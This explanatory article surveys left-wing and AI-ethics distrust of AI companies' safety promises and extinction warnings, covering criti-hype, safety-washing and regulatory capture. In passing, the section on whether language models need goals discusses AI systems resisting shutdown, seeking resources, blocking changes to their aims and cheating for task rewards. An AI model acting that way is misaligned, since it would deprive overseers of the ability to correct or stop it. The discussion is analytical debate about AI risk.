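# Progressive distrust of AI companies and suspicion of extinction warnings

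## What the view claims, who holds it and how it arose

Progressive distrust of AI companies is common among AI-ethics researchers, civil-society groups and left-wing writers. It concerns company leaders' public claims that they can be relied on to keep their technology safe and that the technology may become dangerous enough to wipe out humanity. Many who hold this position believe neither claim. They see the assurances as public relations and the warnings as an odd sort of advertising. The position grew out of arguments over corporate ethics guidelines in the late 2010s and hardened after Google's break with two of its ethics researchers. It took roughly its present form in the spring of 2023, when many people building AI signed a public warning that it could cause human extinction.

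The distrust of AI companies' assurances is aimed at self-governance, the rules that companies write, interpret and enforce for themselves. These include voluntary commitments to a government, as well as safety frameworks, which are published policies stating which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Critics accuse the companies of safety-washing, which means presenting work or promises as safety measures when they do little to reduce risk. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender described the commitments that AI executives made to President Biden in the summer of 2023 as "toothless" in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2024). On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed another set of voluntary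 standards at the White House. Two days later the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, speaking in Goodman's *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026), said the industry was lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid liability under existing laws.

The distrust is directed at warnings about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. In this debate the term mostly means extinction caused by AI. Critics call much of the talk about this risk criti-hype, a word from an essay by Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech. Criti-hype is criticism that accepts and spreads a company's inflated claims about its own technology. On this view, warning that a product might end civilisation also promotes it as very powerful. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate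 says* (2026) quotes Bender's remarks to the BBC about a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". Critics usually also argue that talk of existential risk is a distraction, taking attention and resources away from the damage AI already does through discrimination, surveillance, job loss, military use and the burdens of data centres.

The charge of criti-hype is that forecasts of extinction are exaggerated and that exaggerating them is profitable. A warning that benefits the person who gives it can still be true, and a false one can be sincere. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in Undark in 2023 against the extinction warnings, but he thought that most of the people who signed them were genuinely worried.

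Both claims feed into arguments about law, which use several specialized terms. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Frontier-risk priorities are policies aimed at catastrophes from those models, such as capability tests, licensing, pauses and compute thresholds (rules that apply only above a set amount of computing power). Regulatory capture is regulation that serves the industry it ought to control. Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. People who think extinction talk is criti-hype will tend to see frontier-risk priorities as regulatory capture in progress, while those who think only that self-governance is a sham may want exactly those policies, enforced with penalties.

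### Holding one claim without the other

Many people hold only one of these two views. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, technology investors who went to work on AI policy in the Trump administration, dismiss the warnings as flatly as Gebru does. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes Sacks as saying that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" and reports that Krishnan called the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people in all areas) a harmful distraction. But their camp fears that overregulation will smother the industry, and their disbelief in extinction has not led them to ask for outside control of the companies.

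Some people who worry about existential risk also distrust AI companies, and have done so for longer than many critics on the left allow. In January 2023, before either of that year's famous letters, a post titled *Beware safety-washing* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worried about existential risk write. After drafting it, its author found that a very similar post had already appeared on the neighbouring site LessWrong. The post compared safety-washing to greenwashing, as when a hotel asks guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake and saves on laundry. It argued that an AI company could choose whichever idea of safety suits it, or start a safety team, show it off to the press and give it little power. The harms would include a false sense of security and a weaker incentive to do expensive safety work.

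Gebru could have agreed with most of the post's list, but not with its claim that a company is safety-washing when it says "safety" and means making its models unbiased and not hateful. AI-ethics researchers consider that the real work, and see preparing for a machine takeover as the diversion. So the two camps make the same accusation but would base it on different evidence. A commenter under the post wrote that one can measure a firm's carbon emissions, but nobody agrees on the correct approach to AI safety, and the term "safety-washing" might become a "bludgeon" against anyone who prefers a different approach. Another commenter thought the post too mild and wanted a moratorium on developing AGI, because the existence of safety teams at the big companies had "placated" people who ought to have been alarmed.

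### Who holds the view, and what each stresses

Gebru is its best-known advocate. With Joy Buolamwini she wrote a 2018 study showing that facial-analysis software did far worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. She now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which, according to Fortune (2022), studies AI from the perspective of the places and people most likely to suffer its harms. Her objection to the companies is partly about engineering. In a 2026 interview with the AI Now Institute she argued that a model built to do everything "is never going to be safe", because nobody has defined its task or can say what correct output would be. Her example was OpenAI's speech-recognition model, Whisper, which doctors use for patient notes. Older transcription software misheard words, but Whisper has inserted whole invented passages, including one about a man with a "terror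 knife". She would rather see many small organisations share resources and build tools for particular jobs, as Te Hiku Media does for the Māori language. Her argument about safety is close to a complaint AI-safety researchers make, that no one knows how to test a system this general.

Hanna, DAIR's director of research, and Bender, a professor at the University of Washington, wrote the book *The AI Con* and concentrate on language and salesmanship. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* (2025), they describe "doomers" and "boosters" as two sides of the same coin, because both groups hold that AI is imminent and inevitable and differ only about the ending. Hanna adds that the two groups are often the same people, but the example given is shaky. Hanna said that the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario with one ending in which everybody dies, works at OpenAI, but Daniel Kokotajlo had left the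 company in 2024 and become a critic of it. In an October 2024 answer on the website of *The AI Con*, Hanna said people should instead fear employers who buy AI tools on a promise, lay off full-time staff and hire them back for less.

*Artificial Power* (2025), from the AI Now Institute, a policy research group in the United States, treats AI as a matter of concentrated corporate power and says its case stands "whether or not the technology even works well". It calls AGI a "mythology", a story about an inevitable future that suits the firms telling it, and criticizes the attention spent on "the moral quandaries of hypothetical worlds". Bender and Hanna, by contrast, wrote in 2024 that language models have no ability to reason, a claim that is much harder to maintain given the models of 2026. The institute's argument is about who owns the models, so improvements in the models don't weaken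 it and may strengthen it.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based group that monitors automated decision-making, came to the subject through European regulation. In 2019 it complained that industry had talked a group of experts out of setting firm prohibitions.

Socialist writers and organisers share most of these positions but put labour and ownership first. *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype*, an essay in Umbau, the journal of a German art and design school, is a fair example of the academic writing. It contrasts the thrill of a machine takeover with "arduous social struggles for reproductive rights, housing, or a living wage", and points to the gig workers in Kenya whose labour makes a chatbot seem clever. For a wider readership, the left-wing site Truthout ran an opinion piece by Talia Ringer in September 2026 under a headline accusing AI company leaders of capitalising on fear to lobby for regulations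 that suit them.

Most of these people belong to, or draw on, AI ethics, the research community focused on present harms, fairness, labour and corporate power. AI safety is the community focused on preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control, including existential risk. A researcher in AI ethics might ask which people a welfare agency's software wrongly cuts off from benefits, and who profited from the contract. A researcher in AI safety might ask whether a future, more capable model would shut down when instructed to.

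AI-safety and AI-ethics groups also differ in their funding, though the divide is less clear than either side suggests. AI safety has relied heavily on fortunes made in technology and on the AI companies' own research budgets. The Musk Foundation gave about $4.2 million in 2021 to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, and was its largest listed donor that year, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. AI-ethics groups rely more on universities and general philanthropic foundations, and many consider independence from the industry necessary for honest work. Hanna and Bender complain that too much AI research comes from corporate labs or from academics with disproportionate industry funding. DAIR built its own small computing cluster to avoid renting from Amazon or Google. Gebru says the cluster has a one-time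 cost of $400,000, compared with almost $2 million a year for equivalent cloud services. But ethics teams have also worked inside the companies, and what happened to one of them strongly influenced the view.

### From "ethics-washing" to the Google dismissals

The vocabulary came first. In 2018 and 2019, a group of 52 experts drafted ethics guidelines for AI for the European Commission. In slides for a European Parliament event, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Four of the 52 were philosophers, including Thomas Metzinger himself. When the guidelines came out in April 2019, he called them a compromise he was not proud of and also the best text in the world on the subject, in an article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In a speech to university leaders reported by Times Higher Education, he called the wider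 practice ethics-washing, which he defined as the attempt to "organise and cultivate ethical debates" in order to delay regulation.

Later retellings tend to omit that Metzinger also wanted the guidelines to deal with long-term dangers such as superintelligence, which he thought very unlikely but not something to ignore. According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, two other members, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave if that material stayed in, and it shrank to a footnote. Haggstrom (2019), a Swedish mathematician who writes about existential risk, endorsed Metzinger's charge the day after publication. So the accusation of ethics washing was originally compatible with worry about extinction.

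Rodrigo Ochigame made an American version of the argument in The Intercept the same year. He called Silicon Valley's promotion of "ethical AI" a "strategic lobbying effort" that had enlisted universities to give it legitimacy. Part of his evidence came from the debate over facial recognition. San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville had banned its use by the city, while Microsoft lobbied, most notably in Washington state, for milder laws that would require technical fixes such as tests for bias. Ochigame added that big firms may prefer mild regulation to none, because they can afford compliance teams and smaller rivals cannot. Critics later made the same point about laws on frontier AI.

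In 2020 Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team. With Bender and others, they wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It warned of the models' financial cost and environmental harm, and of their tendency to reproduce racism from the internet text they learn from. The title reflects Bender's argument that a language model, which repeatedly picks a likely next word, can produce convincing sentences without meaning anything by them, much as a parrot does. "Stochastic" means that chance plays a part in the choice of each word.

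Google's managers wanted the paper withdrawn or the names of Google employees taken off it. Gebru objected, and her employment ended in December 2020. The dispute began with the paper but was probably about more than that, and accounts of her departure differ. Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) says Google fired her for writing the paper, the AI Now Institute says it was for raising discrimination in the workplace, and Google maintained that she had resigned. Two months later, Google fired Mitchell, who had been searching work correspondence for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said Mitchell had broken its rules on confidential files.

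Critics cared less about the details than about who had final authority. Google had hired people to find problems with its technology, and when they found some in a product line it cared about, it could overrule them and then remove them. She Writes AI's *Warnings Ignored* describes internal watchdogs at technology companies as "designed to fail". One case cannot establish that about every company, but even Google's version of events shows that an in-house team is independent only as long as its employer allows. Resignations from AI companies in 2026 have since raised the question of whether safety staff are also independent only on those terms.

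### The letters of 2023

In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it, along with more than 1,000 others within days and eventually over 27,000. A few early signatures, including Xi Jinping's, were fake. The letter asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reproduces another sentence from the letter, which any of the critics might have written: "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders."

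The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" in support, and the paper's authors objected. Mitchell, by then at the AI company Hugging Face, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's priorities benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". On 31 March she, Gebru, Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major published a joint reply. They agreed with some of the recommendations, including watermarks to help people tell synthetic media from real, and said they had proposed such things in 2021. But they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. The dangers they had described come from people and companies and don't require a machine with a mind: the concentration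 of power in few hands, the reproduction of oppression and the damage done by wasteful energy use.

The second warning, on 30 May, was a single sentence from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, the University of Toronto computer scientist often called a godfather of AI. The statement suited the critics' case better than the March letter, which had called for a halt to the industry's most valuable work. It made no specific demands, and people who ran the companies in question had signed it. Calo wondered in Undark why Dr Frankenstein was holding the pitchfork. He also took the word "priority" as an admission that attention is finite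 and that more of it for extinction would mean less for everything else.

Hinton's signature also caused resentment. He had just left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers, and the press admired him for it. The Umbau essay pointed out that he had not supported his female colleagues' criticism while he worked there.

Gebru's view has changed little since. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026), an episode of Gil Duran's podcast, she recalled asking Musk in 2015 why he feared AI more than climate change. She said he answered that climate change would not kill every single human. She thinks such warnings carry a coded message that the technology will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic stepped up the rhetoric ahead of their planned stock-market listings and now use it as an excuse not to list.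 Her account of their motives is hard to test from the rhetoric alone, because it would explain the rhetoric equally well whether or not the companies went ahead with the listings.

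## The arguments that extinction warnings serve AI companies

Lee Vinsel's essay "You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype", which gave critics the word "criti-hype", appeared in 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, and was mostly about social media. Two of its targets were Shoshana Zuboff, whose book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) describes technology companies using personal data to predict and modify people's behaviour, and "The Social Dilemma" (2020), a Netflix documentary that warned of the same power. In Vinsel's view, such critics accepted the companies' sales claims that their technology was astonishingly powerful, but presented that power as frightening. He called this "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", since critics who repeat a company's claims make them easier to believe.

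In Pluralistic's *Don't believe Obama's Big Tech criti-hype*, the novelist and anti-monopoly campaigner Cory Doctorow explained how companies make money from criticism that exaggerates their power. Advertisers pay Google and Facebook a premium because the companies tell them that targeted advertisements can steer people's behaviour. Doctorow thought the evidence for that was weak. Procter & Gamble stopped spending $100 million a year on online advertising and saw no drop in sales. Facebook tried to get 61 million users to vote, and about 280,000 extra people did, fewer than one in 200. When Barack Obama blamed "the algorithm" for radicalising people, Doctorow pointed out that Google could use the accusation in its sales literature.

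Törnberg (2025), in *Hype, financial narratives, and self-fulfilling prophecies in surveillance capitalism*, applies the same reasoning to investors. A story about a company that can lock in its users and control their behaviour alarms scholars but leads shareholders to expect monopoly profits. The shareholders' money then gives the company real power, whether or not the story was true. Uber's backers believed that every new driver and passenger would make the service cheaper and harder to compete with. Their capital paid for $5 rides, which seemed to confirm this. Uber, Lyft and DoorDash could also afford to spend $200 million on a ballot campaign to get around a Californian law protecting their drivers.

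Törnberg ends by suggesting that talk of AI destroying or enslaving humanity may work in the same way. But he also notes that Uber and Airbnb did become profitable, partly because of that investment. Their example weakens the case for dismissing a forecast about AI because it attracts capital, since a story that starts as hype can end up true.

Criti-hype may also lead to bad laws. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI products that claim to do impossible things, gives the example of software that supposedly reads emotions from faces. The US senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments would use it to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. A law based on that fear might ban the software at protests but let employers use it on job applicants, who are harmed because it doesn't work. The law would also support the manufacturers' claim that the software works. The paper calls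 fears like Merkley's "wishful worries" and contrasts them with "actual agonies".

Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode about Vinsel's essay, extended the idea to machines that launch nuclear weapons or turn everyone into paperclips. By 2024 Vinsel's complaint was broader. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises his view that academics who publicly denounce technology's harms often go on to study the latest fashionable invention, which few people use yet and has hurt nobody.

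Doctorow and Törnberg had evidence that the claims made for targeted advertising were exaggerated as well as profitable. That evidence doesn't apply to AI models, which can do far more than they could in 2021. Most of the arguments about extinction warnings are about how the warnings benefit AI companies.

### Warnings as advertising

Richard Seymour, a Marxist writer, made a full version of the case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, saying there was a high chance that AI would escape human control and cause extinction. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, publicly agreed and put the chance of extinction by AI within a decade above 10%. Seymour asks why a senior employee would say this with the company's apparent approval. He answers that a machine able to wipe out humanity would be immensely powerful, so it would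 deserve a huge share of society's resources and make its builders' work the most important in the world.

Seymour argues that people who believe in a 10% chance of extinction keep building AI because, for them, "the risk is the justification". They reason that if conscientious people hold back, unscrupulous people will get there first, so the greater the danger, the more the world needs a careful company at the front. This reasoning helped to justify founding OpenAI in 2015 as a rival to DeepMind. Several companies do explain themselves this way, but some people who warn of extinction don't accept the argument, including Coxon, who quit.

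In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who chairs the communication department at Boston College, reaches a similar conclusion from the study of advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering very large stock-market listings, and companies worth that much need to be selling something extraordinary. A buyer may reason that software powerful enough to end civilisation can also handle office tasks such as email. Serazio thinks the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", and that the risk can also be real.

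Some of Serazio's own evidence fits the argument badly. He studied more than seventy commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. Commercials of this kind sell convenience, such as help with running a book club or writing a child's fan letter. The obvious reply is that households aren't the audience for talk of extinction, and that investors hear it differently. Evidence about investors is mixed. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* sets Anthropic's regular warnings beside the tens of billions of dollars it has raised, but a company with a popular product would probably have raised a great deal without the warnings. AI shares fell in September 2026 while executives were giving some of their gravest warnings, but a few days of share prices can't show much either.

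Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, so his argument is about the effect of the warnings rather than the motive. To show that executives warn of extinction to raise money or delay regulation, someone would need internal messages, or a record of executives falling silent when the warnings started losing their companies money. Evidence that the warnings bring in money or political favours, whatever the speaker intends, would come from investment, opinion and law. Proving one claim wouldn't prove the other, because a sincere warning can still help a company and a cynical one can fail to.

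Because extinction warnings can benefit AI companies, critics sometimes assume that the companies issue them for that reason, or that the idea came from the industry. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls extinction a story that the AI industry itself has imposed. The industry has spread the story, but it didn't invent it. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described machines improving themselves in an "intelligence explosion", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded.

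If effects are what matter, the industry's opponents can also produce criti-hype. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that protesters and academics who attack "AI" as one vast menace confirm the picture that technology leaders use to exaggerate their products and their market value. But in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (2026), the journalist Brian Merchant suggests that the idea that AI could kill everyone could help the movement against the big technology companies, because what they are really doing is bad enough, though he is sure that AI won't exterminate anyone. The same warning might both impress investors and recruit protesters, and reasoning alone can't show which effect is larger, though experiments and surveys can help.

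### Whether a language model needs goals to be dangerous

A true warning could sell a product as well as a false one, so Seymour also attacks the theory behind the warnings. According to that theory, which he traces to Bostrom, a machine can become very capable without acquiring decent aims, and training may leave it with an aim that nobody intended. Almost any aim would give it reasons to avoid being switched off, to gather resources and to stop people from changing the aim. Bostrom calls these instrumental goals because they are steps towards something else.

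Seymour objects that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. It is a fixed mathematical function that people run repeatedly. When researchers say a model "wants" something, they are taking what philosophers call the intentional stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. A goal in this sense only describes patterns in the model's output. Seymour thinks a description can't cause anything, so it can't give rise to further goals such as self-preservation. He thinks the fear of extinction depends on confusing this description with an inner drive.

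He may well be right that models have no inner drives, but his conclusion doesn't follow, as his own example shows. A thermostat has no desires, but its mechanism switches on the boiler, and if an electrician wires it backwards it will overheat the house. "Goal" is shorthand for what the mechanism does, and the mechanism is a real cause. A chess program has no wish to win either, but it protects its queen because its search for winning positions keeps finding moves that keep the queen. In that sense, protecting the queen is an instrumental goal produced by calculation. The scenario that worries AI-safety researchers requires a system that is good at choosing actions by their likely results, whether or not it feels anything.

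Seymour's description of the technology is also incomplete. A single run of a language model does lack persistence over time, but an AI agent is a larger program that runs the model repeatedly, lets it use other software, stores its notes and feeds the results back in. The agent can therefore work at a task for hours while the underlying function stays the same. Training also involves more than closing the gap between the model's prediction and the correct answer, because developers commonly then reward the model for completing tasks, which can also reward cheating.

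The objection is still partly right, because a pattern that researchers see in a test may not hold anywhere else. A model that resists shutdown in one contrived situation may comply in the next. To threaten humanity, a system would have to behave consistently over a long period, in unfamiliar conditions and against people trying to stop it. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence about this possibility than the thermostat comparison, which doesn't rule it out, or the reply, which doesn't make it likely.

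Some routes to catastrophe don't depend on the machine's goals. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the danger of AI with bad aims from the danger of accidents and misuse. It cites a case in which researchers used drug-design software to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. The harmful purpose in such a case would come from the person using the software. Risto Uuk, one of the seven philosophers and social scientists who wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so critics have some reason to read it warily.

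### The distraction argument

Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that existential risk is "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms", whatever tech executives believe. Altman, Amodei and Musk had just joined calls for a slowdown in AI development, and Lennard found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

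A second Jacobin writer, Branko Marcetic, connects hype to those harms more directly. *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that exaggerating AI's abilities has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready, and that users who don't know the technology are more likely to accept its mistakes. If so, inflated claims help cause present harms as well as distract from them. This is plausible for claims about accuracy but less so for extinction warnings, since a hospital manager who believed a system might escape human control would have a reason not to buy it.

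Most versions of the distraction argument appear in opinion articles and interviews, and few spell out each step. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it with two premises. The first is that talk about existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives who favour self-regulation dominate policy debates, helps companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. The second is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does now. They then test each alleged effect by asking whether it exists, whether the warnings caused it and whether it would distract anyone.

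| Alleged effect | Does it exist? | Did the warnings cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry | Not necessarily. Money can go to present and future problems |
| Executives dominate policy debates and favour self-regulation | Partly. Academics, politicians and civil-society figures also signed the 2023 extinction statement | Probably not. Executives in many industries have long had this influence | It could, but companies behave this way without such warnings |
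| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | Little evidence. Google's chief executive openly called biased output from its Gemini image generator unacceptable | Probably not. Whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using staff agreements to keep safety concerns from regulators | Somewhat, if the talk is abstract and plays down current harms |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | Doubtful. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes | Doubtful. The same governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | In principle |

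Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, because attention isn't always fixed and alarm about one danger may draw attention to others. They concede some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about today's AI might spend money on removing bias from training data, which might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. They conclude that the distraction claims are "largely unsupported".

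Critics would probably answer that the middle test misses their point, because few of them believe that extinction warnings made technology executives powerful. Lennard complains that people who already have power find the warnings a convenient way to change the subject. That could be true even if companies would have sought self-regulation without the warnings.

They could also say that the paper makes the wrong comparison. Interest in present harms may have grown since 2023 and still be smaller than it would have been without the warnings. Public concern may be able to expand, but a legislative committee has limited hours for hearings, and the hours it uses for bioweapons are unavailable for welfare fraud software. A failed bill on catastrophic risk also took up some of that time. The Google example gives the paper little support either, because biased pictures embarrassed the company worldwide,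 whereas a person who loses a benefit because of a faulty algorithm usually has no way to embarrass those responsible.

These objections are fair, and they do more to weaken the paper's case than to support the critics'. Anyone who says that attention was lost needs to show where it went. Critics who compare the present with a world in which the 2023 letters never appeared make their claim much harder both to refute and to support, because the comparison can't be checked directly. Counts of news coverage, research and funding can at least narrow the dispute.

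### Warnings and regulatory capture

A third argument is that extinction warnings help AI companies shape the rules that govern them. A 2023 editorial in the journal Nature, as summarised by Swoboda and colleagues, objected that talk of doomsday lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate discussion of AI's risks. In the fuller version of the argument, the danger sounds so technical that only the people who build the most advanced models could understand or test for it, so officials turn to them for advice. The companies then get either permission to regulate themselves or rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't. The philosopher David Thorstad adds that the warnings let companies present themselves as careful about safety, which relieves the pressure on them to fix the harms they already cause.

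The part about expertise is convincing, and it also applies to industries that have never warned of extinction. In his Pluralistic essay, Doctorow describes how regulators of an industry controlled by a handful of companies usually end up hiring from those companies, because almost everyone who understands the industry is an executive at one of them. His examples include Boeing, which certified the 737 Max's original software itself, with lethal results. Tobacco and energy companies also greatly influenced policy, usually by claiming that their products were safer than they were.

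Capture therefore doesn't depend on fear, so critics need to show that fear makes it easier. Fear could make officials feel dependent on the companies, but it could also persuade them that the companies need watching. Swoboda and colleagues think it would be risky for a company to stress future dangers, since this would probably bring more regulation now. Some on the left do conclude that the dangers call for regulation. Futrelle (2026) sums up this view as "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively" in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, and the socialist writer Leigh Phillips has answered the criti-hype charge directly.

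Critics also tend to conflate two accusations: that companies warn of extinction to win self-regulation, and that they do it to burden smaller competitors. Companies with the first motive should be lobbying against binding rules, while those with the second should be lobbying for them, especially rules that are expensive to follow. A company might do both in different places, or support a law in public and weaken it in private. But someone who treats support for a law and opposition to it as equally good proof of capture is no longer testing the idea. Lobbying records are useful here because they show what companies asked for.

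### Warnings as an ideology

Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres attribute the warnings to a set of beliefs. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL, which, according to DAIR's *TESCREAL*, stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to improve the human body and mind, and extropians were an especially optimistic branch of that movement. Singularitarians expect machine intelligence to outpace ours, and cosmists look forward to intelligence spreading through space. Rationalists, in this sense, belong to an online community that is devoted to clearer thinking and has long worried about AI. Effective altruists try to find ways to do the most good with limited money and time, and longtermists believe that protecting the distant future is among the most important things anyone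 can do.

In "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres trace the moral outlook behind the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that the movement's racism, ableism and other prejudices are still widespread among people trying to build AGI. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps their makers evade accountability.

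Bender and Hanna make a related argument in *The AI Con*. They think "artificial intelligence" is a misleading name for ordinary automation, and that the name helps a few companies gather power. They therefore describe boosters and doomers as two sides of one coin. Seymour similarly calls malevolent superintelligence the dark counterpart of the "singularity", the moment when AI is supposed to improve itself beyond human understanding.

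The ideological argument attributes to people in AI a belief that AGI will bring either paradise or ruin, depending on who builds it. That belief would explain why some people start AI companies and others resign over the risk of extinction. Pure cynicism can't explain the resignations, because nobody would resign over what they thought was only an advertising slogan, and people who thought only of the danger would have no reason to start a company. The belief also suggests why some clever and sincere people find a speculative catastrophe more urgent than a wrongful arrest.

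The link to eugenics is a weak argument that the warnings are false. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who did much to develop modern statistics, were both eugenicists, but correlation coefficients still work. An idea with ugly origins has to be checked on its merits, like any other. The acronym also groups together allies and opponents of the companies. Many rationalists and effective altruists have worked at AI companies or funded their research, while others would like to shut them down. The comparison of boosters and doomers to two sides of a coin has a similar problem. A person who campaigns to stop the building of AGI may agree with the boosters that it is possible, but can't think it inevitable. Hinton became alarmed after a career spent developing neural networks, so membership of the bundle doesn't explain his worry.

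### How much to discount an interested witness

This makes it hard for non-experts to decide what to make of a warning from a company that may profit from it. The figures in the following example are made up and don't estimate the real risk from AI.

Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. An AI company is 80% likely to issue a warning if it is real, but 60% likely to issue one even if it isn't, because warnings are good for business. In 1,000 such cases, the danger would be real in 100, and the company would warn in 80 of those. It would also give 540 false warnings in the other 900. Only 80 of the 620 warnings would be true, so after hearing one the reader should put the chance that the danger is real at about 13%. A source with nothing to gain might be equally likely to warn of a real danger but only 20% likely to warn of an unreal one. It would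 give 80 true warnings and 180 false ones, so its warning should raise the reader's estimate to about 31%.

The company's motive removes most of the warning's value as evidence, but it doesn't make the danger less likely than the reader first thought. Even if the company would be just as likely to issue the warning whether or not the danger was real, the reader's estimate would stay at 10%. To go lower, the reader would have to believe that the company is more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is one, and hardly any critic argues that.

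Critics and defenders are in effect arguing largely about the 60% figure. It should be high if warnings reliably bring in money and favours, but lower if they bring regulation and frighten customers, because a company would then be foolish to give false ones. The figure should probably also differ from speaker to speaker. A chief executive preparing a stock-market listing has more to gain than a researcher who resigns, though people who resign may gain attention and standing among those who agree with them.

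The number of people giving the warning matters less than it seems. Two disinterested sources of the kind described above would raise the reader's estimate from 10% to 64%, but only if they had reached the conclusion independently. If both had read the same books and had the same friends, the second would add very little. Gebru and Torres's account of a shared ideology is more useful as a reason not to count several hundred signatures as several hundred separate judgements than as a refutation.

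Motives matter even less when a warning comes with reasons that other people can examine. Readers can look for flaws in an argument about instrumental goals without trusting Anthropic, and can judge whether the three tests are fair without trusting Uuk. They rely most on a company's word when they can't check its claims, such as the results of its unpublished experiments. The same reasoning applies when a company says its model is safe, which it has an even more obvious motive to say.

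## Checks on whether companies keep their safety promises

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, which Hanna and Bender later called toothless. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies agreed to test models for dangers, share information about risks, reward outsiders who find flaws, label AI-made pictures and sound, publish reports, study harms to society and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. They also agreed to protect their model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept these commitments.

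In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the wording of the eight commitments to split them into 30 yes-or-no items. They then looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had done what each item described by the end of 2024. Two team members separately scored all 480 company-item pairs and agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of 30 items), and Apple scored lowest, with 13%.

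Companies did best on labelling pictures and sound, with an average of 92%. That average is inflated because companies that make neither got full marks. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure can be right, because the other five companies got at most two of the three available points.

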